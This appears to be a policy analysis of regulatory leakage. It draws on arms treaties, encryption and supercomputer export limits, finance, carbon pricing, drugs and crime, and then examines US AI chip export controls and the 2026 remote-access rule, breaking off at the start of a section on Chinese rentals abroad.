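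The launcher was a practical unit for a treaty without inspectors, because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile. The agreement also explicitly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles, as long as they did not enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent.

Both sides then fitted each missile with several warheads, each with its own target, using a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). The Federation of American Scientists collected the following totals of strategic warheads from the Pentagon's annual reports.

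| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 (freeze signed in May) | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | More than 4,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

This looks like displacement from launchers to warheads. Gerard Smith, head of the US arms control agency, had warned of this in 1969, saying that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger (2016) argues in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that SALT I spurred the arms race. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

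The timing of the American buildup fits this argument poorly. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and had stopped adding land-based missiles by then, so the freeze on those launchers did not constrain it. If the freeze had pushed the United States into MIRVs, its warhead count should have grown faster afterward. Instead, growth slowed from about 1,100 warheads a year in the eighteen months before mid-1972 to about 930 a year in the three years after.

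The case is stronger for the Soviet Union, which had been adding some 200 land-based missiles a year before the freeze, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The freeze stopped this, and in 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads. Some of this growth in warheads would have happened anyway. In 1969 Smith's agency had predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on its largest missile by 1978.

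The negotiators could have included MIRVs. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), a ban on flight tests could have been monitored without inspections on the ground, but the United States mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger later gave several reasons for going ahead with MIRVs: they were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, American officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten theirs, and Soviet negotiators had ignored hints about a ban.

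Later agreements moved slowly towards counting warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, capped the number of missiles that could carry several warheads and the number of warheads on each type. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes MIRVs as "only moderately limited" by the treaty. START I, signed in 1991, nineteen years after the freeze, was the first treaty between the two sides to limit total warheads, to 6,000 each.

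Even that total depended on counting rules. START I counted a bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many it carried. The Federation of American Scientists therefore expected the two countries to have 16,000 warheads between them in 1998, although the nominal limit was 12,000. That was about a third fewer than the 23,300 they had in 1990, while governments often advertised a cut of half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Far Is Down?* reports that New START later limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026.

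SALT I stopped the growth in Soviet land-based launchers. An American official quoted in *The SALT Process* said that both countries had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972, but considered the companion treaty on missile defences a substantial success. That treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. It removed much of the reason for MIRVs, since one of their purposes had been to overwhelm Soviet defences, but both sides kept deploying them.

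The extra warheads may also have made the balance more dangerous. One missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. *SALT II*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official history, concludes that arms racing was "exacerbated" because the agreements allowed modernisation and did not limit MIRV technology. The American MIRV programme was under way before the talks began, so it is more accurate to say that SALT I failed to stop it.

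### Encryption keys

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products that used certain ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. The key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. A search for a 128-bit key on the same machines would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

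Freethink's *Governing AGI* says the weak standard became the global default because companies disliked keeping separate American and foreign versions. This slightly overstates the case, since Netscape did offer Americans a browser with 128-bit keys. But getting it took extra effort, and many Americans used the 40-bit version, so a limit on exports unintentionally weakened security at home.

Strong encryption also spread from places and in forms that the rules did not cover. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. That year the American company RSA opened a subsidiary in Australia to sell strong encryption that engineers there had written. The rules covered source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its code on paper, carried the books to Europe and scanned them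 back into a computer.

The government first tried to replace the limit with access to the keys. Under its 1993 Clipper chip proposal, telephones would have used a secret government cipher with 80-bit keys, and two federal agencies would each have held half of what was needed to decrypt a conversation. Few customers wanted the chip. From 1997 the Commerce Department let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

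The licence requirement also raised a constitutional problem. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government over it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the requirement was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but by then the administration had announced it would relax the rules. From January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone could post source code online after notifying the government.

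The regulator had followed the activity for several years and then largely gave up. It is hard to judge how much the limit achieved, because intelligence agencies do not publish what they read. The limit probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. It also left a lasting flaw. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick a browser into using them.

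### Supercomputers

Export limits on computers used MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This unit adjusted a machine's speed for the length of the numbers it handled, much as TPP does for chips today. The United States applied different thresholds to different groups of countries. The table shows the level above which civilian buyers needed a licence in one group of about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India.

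| Date of change | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Early 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months. Stanford researchers who advised the government in 1995 had argued that a workable threshold must be above the speed of machines that buyers can easily get elsewhere and below the speed that important military work requires. As ordinary computers improve, the lower limit rises, so the threshold has to rise too. If the lower limit passes the upper one, no workable threshold remains. In 1998 Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office objected that the researchers' study lacked evidence for its view that widely available machines were already uncontrollable.

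Congress made it harder for the export limits to keep up with the market. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before they exported anything above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries. It also made the president wait 180 days before raising that figure. This moved part of the limit from an agency rule to a statute, which was slower to change. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to come under the controls.

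Buyers could also get round the threshold by connecting slower computers. In 1994 engineers working for NASA had linked sixteen ordinary processors into a cheap parallel computer, which they called Beowulf, and many laboratories copied the idea. The export rule rated each machine separately, so a buyer could order a hundred computers of 1,000 MTOPS each, none of which needed a licence, and connect them. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office concluded that the control system was ineffective because it covered individual computers but not such clusters. A cluster isn't a perfect substitute for a single fast machine, though, because it works best on problems that divide into nearly independent parts and loses time when its computers have to wait for one another's results.

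The measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 counted ordinary microprocessors at a third of the weight given to the vector processors in specialised supercomputers. This refocused the rule on machines that were hard to get elsewhere, but it did little about computers that a buyer connected together after delivery.

The controls still had some effect on sellers. An IBM subsidiary paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million in 1998 for supplying another Russian weapons laboratory, and officials learned from licence applications who was buying the fastest machines. But the limit had stopped working by the end of the 1990s for any machine near the speed of an office computer.

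### How AI chips compare

| Limit | Main outlet | When the rule covered it | Did technical progress overtake the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage | Heavy cruisers | After 8 years | No |
| Missile launchers | More warheads per missile | In part after 7 years, fully after 19 | Partly, through MIRVs |
| Key length | Foreign products and published code | Never; the government lifted most of the limit | Yes |
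| Computer speed | Clusters of slower machines | Never effectively | Yes |

Displacement is clearest for clusters, and for cruisers because navies built them right up to the treaty's limit. Technical progress did more than displacement to make the supercomputer thresholds obsolete, and they would have needed raising even if nobody had tried to avoid them.

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a large project needs a great deal of money, as was true of battleships and missiles. But satellites could count missile silos, whereas an AI chip fits in a suitcase and looks the same whoever owns it. Data centres are easier to see, but their size does not identify the customer. Chip designers can also build products just below the limit, as naval architects did. Limiting a single measure was not enough in either case, so the naval treaties limited gun calibre as well as tonnage,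 and the January 2026 chip rule limits memory bandwidth as well as total processing performance (TPP).

The supercomputer case is an even closer parallel to AI chips. Manufacturers design AI chips to work together in thousands, so a limit on the speed of each chip does not cap the size of a cluster, and the November 2026 cloud rule therefore adds up TPP across chips. But while a buyer in the 1990s could build a cluster from processors on sale in any computer shop, the best AI chips come from one dominant designer and one dominant foundry. A buyer who cannot get them has to use slower chips and spend more on power and networking. A chip threshold therefore has a better chance of lasting, as long as other producers stay behind.

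The encryption case is a closer precedent for trained models than for chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights online, users abroad can copy them as easily as the PGP source code, while chips have to be physically shipped. An export rule can still apply to weights that a company keeps on its own servers.

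## How much activity moves: evidence from finance, climate, drugs and crime

The leakage estimate for American cruisers, 27 to 44 percent, depends on a guess about how many battleships the navy would have built without a treaty. Researchers who study banks, power plants and drug markets can often do better, because a rule covers some firms or regions and leaves out similar ones, or because it starts on a known date. Some of their studies yield a leakage rate, and the others show how often displacement happens or how long it takes.

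### Bank lending

A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money, which usually costs more than deposits or borrowing. A higher requirement therefore tends to reduce lending. Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate requirement for each British-owned bank and each British subsidiary of a foreign bank. These requirements ranged from 8 to 23 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Regulators in foreign banks' home countries supervised those banks' branches in Britain and typically required 8 percent.

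Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses outside finance fell by 5.7 to 8 points. To see whether the branches filled the gap, they matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. For every point that the rule took off the growth of regulated lending, the branches' lending grew by about 3 points more. But the average branch lent only £0.63 billion, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, so the share of lending that the branches replaced was much smaller:

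3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

The true rate is probably higher than a third, since companies could also sell bonds or borrow from banks abroad. Aiyar and colleagues think the branches were the main alternative, because lending to most companies takes local knowledge.

The main weakness is that the Authority might have raised requirements for banks whose customers were already in trouble, and whose lending would have fallen anyway. But its reviews focused on how banks were organised and managed, and the researchers found that loan losses did not predict its decisions. This makes the problem unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

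The study also shows why a binding limit is hard to spot from outside. Most banks held more capital than required, so the requirement could have seemed not to constrain them, yet they cut lending when it rose. Banks with more excess capital seem to have reacted more strongly, probably because they found it harder to raise new capital. An AI developer whose training runs stay well below a threshold may likewise be keeping a margin on purpose.

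### Carbon pricing

An emissions trading system caps the emissions of a group of plants and makes their owners hold a permit for each tonne. If production moves to places without a cap, emissions there rise, which economists call carbon leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both simulations of this effect and studies of what happened after real systems began.

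In 25 simulation studies, the leakage rate averaged 27 percent and ranged from minus 8 to 90 percent. Studies of real systems found much less movement in international trade in goods, the channel that politicians worry about most. Their pooled effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The two figures can't be subtracted, because the studies of real systems measured changes in trade, power generation or investment and mostly did not calculate a leakage rate.

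| What might move | Evidence from real systems |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | No significant effect (3 studies) |
| Emissions within a company | No significant effect on average (4 studies), but some transfers in China |
| Coal power outside the regulated US states | Small, significant increase |
| Other power outside those states | Larger increase, but too uncertain to be significant |
| Investment | Clear movement away from regulated places (4 studies) |

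Part of the gap comes from how governments ran the systems. The European Union gave vulnerable industries many free permits, so most of the trade studies cover years when these industries paid little for their emissions. Umweltbundesamt's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from the German environment agency, also cites low carbon prices and how hard it is to relocate a plant.

Differences in method also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Researchers who follow individual firms miss effects that spread through the whole economy. For example, if Europe burns less coal, the world price may fall and other countries may burn more. Simulations can include this, but many assume that capital stays where it is, so they miss investment that moves abroad. There is also some dissent about the observed record. An analysis on VoxEU found that emissions-heavy activity grew outside the EU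 as regulated industries inside it cut their emissions.

The investment results are the most worrying for a regulator, because a company that won't move an existing cement works may still build its next one elsewhere. China's pilot systems charged only about $5 a tonne on average, yet within about three years companies were directing investment to unregulated regions and abroad. Among European firms, this effect was stronger in industries that relied less on heavy equipment.

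Electricity also leaks easily, because power from across a state border is a near-perfect substitute for local power and the lines already exist. When a group of northeastern US states capped emissions from power plants, their utilities bought more power from gas plants outside the group. In one simulation, leakage from California's system was 45 percent. Chen and colleagues expect less leakage in China, where state-controlled monopolies run the grid.

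In the simulations, each additional 10 percent of world emissions under the cap lowered leakage by nearly 5 percentage points, and border charges or subsidies for domestic producers lowered it by about 9 points. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness was 28 percent when the EU acted alone and 3 percent when China joined it.

### Drug ingredients

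Methamphetamine makers need chemicals, called precursors, that also have lawful uses. In May 1995 the US government shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the market. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that in California the price of the drug then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

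The price returned to normal within four months. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports that purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. Leakage was therefore low at first and then rose steeply as other suppliers took over. It may not have reached 100 percent, because methamphetamine use had been growing before the closures and might have kept growing without them. A single event is also weak evidence of how long a typical disruption lasts.

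Giommoni and colleagues collected 26 studies of 37 attempts to control drug precursors, and judged 14 effective. Success was more common near the top of the supply chain. Both closures of suspect companies worked, compared with 5 of 10 rules on wholesalers and 7 of 25 rules on retail sales. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. Rules failed when they covered chemicals that producers did not use, when they affected only small laboratories, or when suppliers found new sources and routes. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Cunningham was lead author of 12 of them. In seven studies, there was a high risk that other events had influenced the results.

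One of the longest-lasting effects came from extending a rule to cover a substitute. In 1989 the United States began to control potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine. The price of cocaine rose by 36 percent, but the reduction in supply lasted only one to two years. In the early 2000s American production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, surged. After the government began to control that chemical too in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 percent. Researchers saw little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. Other pressures on cocaine supply may have contributed, but the case suggests that controlling the main substitute can achieve more than the original rule.

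Between 2004 and 2006, many American states restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that acted at different times. It found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent but found no change in consumption, which suggests that drugs from elsewhere replaced the lost local production.

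Freylejer and Orr (2023), as reported by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that Mexican imports removed 62 to 83 percent of the price increase that the restrictions would otherwise have caused. They found that prices still rose by 30 to 55 percent, with larger increases far from the Mexican border. Dobkin and colleagues had found no effect on price, so studies disagree about whether the laws achieved anything beyond closing laboratories.

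### Crime

Situational crime prevention makes a crime harder or riskier in a particular place, for example with better locks, street lighting or cameras. Offenders may respond by committing crimes elsewhere, which is called displacement. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that together contained 574 checks for displacement or its opposite. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefit. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

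The 26 percent figure measures how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved, so it is not a leakage rate. Reviewers also coded generously, recording any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the figures only as a general guide. An evaluation that looks at neighbouring streets can also miss a burglar who moves across town. A later review of 43 studies in larger areas also found that displacement was uncommon, which partly answers this concern.

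One explanation for diffusion is that offenders don't know exactly where the cameras stop, so they avoid the whole neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues describe a study that found a similar effect among companies in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, where firms under an emissions cap also cut emissions at facilities outside it. Leakage was negative, perhaps because companies could use energy-saving methods learned at one site at their others.

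### Firms that stop at 49 employees

When a rule has a precise threshold, firms know exactly how to stay outside it. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and unusually many firms stay just below that number. Economists call this bunching and use it to test for avoidance.

To run the test, a researcher plots the number of firms of each size and fits a smooth curve to those far from the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms would be near the threshold without the rule. Suppose it predicts 100 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 90 with 50 to 54, but the actual counts are 125 and 65. The 25 extra firms below the threshold match the 25 missing above it, so about 28 percent of the firms that would have been just over the threshold seem to have stayed under it.

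Bunching also helps to measure what a rule costs. A firm that would otherwise employ 55 people gives up the profit from six workers by stopping at 49, so it must expect the rule to cost at least that much. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and a model of how firms choose their size to estimate that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

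The test can't distinguish between kinds of avoidance. A firm that reports 49 workers may have stopped hiring, misreported its staff or put the next worker in a second company. The test also misses any effect on firms far above the threshold, which may comply and grow more slowly.

For AI, researchers could look at training runs just under 10^26 FLOP, chips just under 21,000 TPP and data centres just under 50 MW. Data centres are the best candidates because permit applications record their size and there are enough of them to compare sizes before and after a rule takes effect. Researchers would have to add up neighbouring applications, since a developer can divide one project, as happened with a Dutch data centre split into three towers. Very few companies can train a model near 10^26 FLOP, so two or three runs just below that line could be a coincidence, and the companies' internal plans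 would be better evidence.

### Why leakage is usually partial

| Rule | Measured displacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UK bank capital requirements | About 33% of the lending cut | Leaves out bonds and loans from abroad |
| Carbon pricing, simulated | 27% on average, from −8% to 90% | Depends on the model's assumptions |
| Carbon pricing, observed | No overall rate; little in goods trade, clear in investment | Few studies, and many free permits |
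| Closure of precursor suppliers, 1995 | No rate; most outcomes nearly recovered in 18 months | One event |
| US state limits on cold medicines | Imports removed 62–83% of the price effect | Measures price, not quantity; studies disagree |
| Situational crime prevention | No rate; displacement in 26% of checks, diffusion in 27% | Counts cases, not their size |
| French 50-employee rules | No rate; bunching below 50 | Cannot separate real from reported size |

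A simple market model explains why replacement is rarely complete. Suppose a rule removes 60 units of supply, and the shortage pushes up the price. For each 1 that the price rises, suppliers outside the rule sell s more units and customers buy d fewer. The price stops rising once these two responses add up to 60, so the leakage rate is:

s ÷ (s + d)

Suppose that for each one-unit rise in price, outside suppliers sell 2 more units (s = 2) and customers buy 4 fewer (d = 4). If regulated suppliers cut 60 units, the price rises by 10. Outside suppliers then add 20 units and customers give up 40, so leakage is 20 out of 60, or 33 percent. Leakage reaches 100 percent only if outside suppliers can expand without raising their price or if customers buy the same amount at any price. For leakage to exceed 100 percent, some other mechanism is needed, such as a fuel becoming cheaper abroad because the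 regulated region has stopped buying it.

The value of s usually grows with time. Immediately after the 1995 closures, no other supplier could replace the missing precursors, and the price tripled. Within months, other suppliers had expanded and the price fell back. An evaluation that stops after a few weeks will therefore underestimate leakage.

### Which conditions apply to AI

A limit on chip manufacture should leak slowly. So few companies make the most advanced chips that s is small for anyone who cannot buy from them, and a rival needs years to build a competitive factory, much longer than drug suppliers needed to find new precursors. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* attributes the success of police action against heroin imports around 2000 to a small number of centralised importers, a small market and the country's isolation as an island. AI chips have similarly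 concentrated suppliers, but their market is huge and not geographically isolated.

For a rule that only limits where a company's chips are, s could be large, because computing crosses borders over a network much as electricity crosses state lines. The power-market results are therefore a better guide for such a rule than those for cement or steel. A second country's participation would matter most if the computing would otherwise go there, as with China in the European carbon model.

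Under carbon pricing, expensive equipment kept existing factories in place, but it did not stop new investment from moving, even when carbon prices were low. AI companies are still building much of the capacity they plan to use, so they can put it in a new location without abandoning an old one. A company with a large data centre under construction has less freedom to move, at least until it needs the next one.

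The small number of AI firms also makes averages less useful. With 173 bank branches, an unusual decision by one hardly changes the result. If four companies account for most large training runs and one moves abroad, measured leakage could jump from zero to a quarter or more. The crime results apply least well to AI, because large developers can pay lawyers and engineers to find out exactly what a rule doesn't cover.

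## From chip sales to rented computing

American controls on AI chips began as limits on where chips could be shipped. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration required a licence to supply anyone in China with leading graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most AI models, and planned to refuse almost every application. The rule also applied to GPUs made in foreign factories. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains that the United States claimed jurisdiction over any such chip made even partly with American equipment, which every chip factory uses. But the rule did not cover a GPU shipped to Malaysia, even if everyone who used it was in Beijing.

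### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first revision came a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, was part of a package that changed how the government measured chips. The package also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop goods reaching China through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Exporters also needed a licence for chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the chips were going, so a Chinese company could no longer get round the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

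The rule did not specify whether chips that a Malaysian company bought and then rented to a Chinese customer were also "for" that customer. Companies had reason to think they were not. BIS had advised in a January 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing, because the customer sends a job to a distant computer and gets the results back without receiving the machine. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were also not among the 43 countries, so a local company there could buy H100s without a licence.

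In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to control how many chips each country could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, sorted the world into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could receive unlimited chips. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to Washington. Small orders needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

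Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, which chip companies and allied governments had protested. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 7,000 H100s.

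Congress worked on the gap separately, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself if the department found that the access could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It has not become law and will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

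Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they still needed a licence to send chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The guidance did not settle who could rent chips. The BIS rule on renting, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

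### What the November 2026 rule requires

A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese buyers faced in 2022.

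The threshold applies to the combined chips of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, even if the links between them are only digital. Sites without such links count separately. This makes the rule tighter for training than for inference. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so dividing the run between sites would normally link them in the way the rule describes. A company that only wants to answer users' questions could run a separate copy of its model on 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites and stay under the threshold at all of them.

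Under export law, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. To show that it did not know, a chip seller has to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them, and be ready to give BIS the answers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that a seller may also need a licence if the data centre's customer is an intermediary training a model for a Chinese company, even though the intermediary comes from an unrestricted country.

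These duties continue after delivery. If a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change as a new transfer within Thailand, so the data centre must get a licence even if another company imported the chips. BIS can also add much narrower rules to the general one by telling a particular company in writing that a specified shipment needs a licence, as WilmerHale notes.

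Data centres that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then isn't enough. BIS warns that operators that continue without a licence may face future export restrictions, but does not specify which.

The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers these less of a security threat. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception makes a cloud rule depend partly on how the chips are used, which is much harder to check, because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The rule therefore requires that the system be used "exclusively" for recommendations, but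 a data centre would need to know what its customer is running to confirm this.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. As National Law Review explains, it restricts exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s there without triggering the new control, though a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence to offer it the same service. Some Chinese demand might therefore move to the United States, which would run against the rule's purpose of keeping American computing away from Chinese labs. However, American officials can more easily obtain records from a provider in Virginia than from one in Johor.

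### The older rule and Nvidia's 51 percent

BIS bases its claim that the 2023 rule already covered renting on the words "for an entity". In the preamble to the new rule, it says these words always applied if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, using more than 50 percent of the centre's total computing. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation should report themselves. If BIS is right, some data centres had been breaking the law for up to three years while relying on BIS's own published guidance.

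The 50 percent test and the new threshold cover different sites. A small data centre with mostly Chinese customers can fail the 50 percent test but pass the new threshold, and a large one can do the reverse.

Shortly before BIS released the rule, Nvidia demanded that data centres do 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese companies, which closely matches the 50 percent test. Nvidia may have been trying to comply with the older rule as BIS read it, though Tom's Hardware does not give Nvidia's reasons. The table shows how the three limits apply to invented sites, assuming that each H100 brings in the same amount of business.

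| H100s at the site | Rented to Chinese companies | TPP rented to them | Over the 12,000,000 threshold? | Over half, as BIS reads the 2023 rule? | Meets Nvidia's 51 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 77.6 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes | No |

The third site meets Nvidia's limit while renting Chinese companies more than six times the amount of computing at which BIS requires a licence. For large sites, Nvidia's limit is therefore much looser than the government's. It also gets looser as a site grows, because it is a percentage, so an operator that adds other customers can take on more Chinese ones.

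On 30 November Nvidia added a second condition. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The software can track where a processor is so that the US government can audit it. This should help to catch chips moved to China, but it is less useful against renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

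### How much computing fits under the threshold

TPP measures speed, so it takes a few assumptions to work out how large a model a company could train just below the threshold. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice, training runs get well under that, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips do useful work at 40 percent of their peak rate, the threshold's 758 H100s perform:

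758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. They would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the training compute at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. This assumes that they run continuously on a single model, with no failures and no time spent on experiments. The table varies the other assumptions.

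| Arithmetic and utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Months to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30 percent | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17 |
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 2.3 × 10^24 | 13 |
| 16-bit, 50 percent | 2.9 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 8-bit, 40 percent | 4.7 × 10^24 | 6 |

The last row matters because Chinese labs already train with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, used them for much of the arithmetic in its V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final version took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same work would take about five months on 757 H100s, just under the threshold. That excludes earlier experiments, which DeepSeek did not count. Still, the threshold would barely hinder a lab that wanted to train another V3, but it would severely restrict one that wanted to compete at the frontier. At 40 percent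 utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, compared with four years at full speed.

The threshold also treats newer chips unevenly. By National Law Review's figures, it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s to exceed it, but only 223 of the later B300s. The B300 has a higher TPP because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but its 16-bit speed is about the same. A company that trains with 16-bit numbers would therefore get about a third less computing under the threshold from B300s than from B200s. The H200 benefited from the opposite problem under the chip rule, because TPP did not count an improvement that helped customers.

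The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice as large as the new threshold and renewed every year, so a customer could have accumulated about 3,400 H100s after two years. The new threshold never renews and limits the computing that restricted companies can use at once. WilmerHale expects more companies to reach it than would have exceeded the older allowance.

### What Chinese companies rented abroad

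There is good evidence that Chinese companies rented American chips abroad, but the evidence on how much they rented is patchy and comes in forms that should not be added together.

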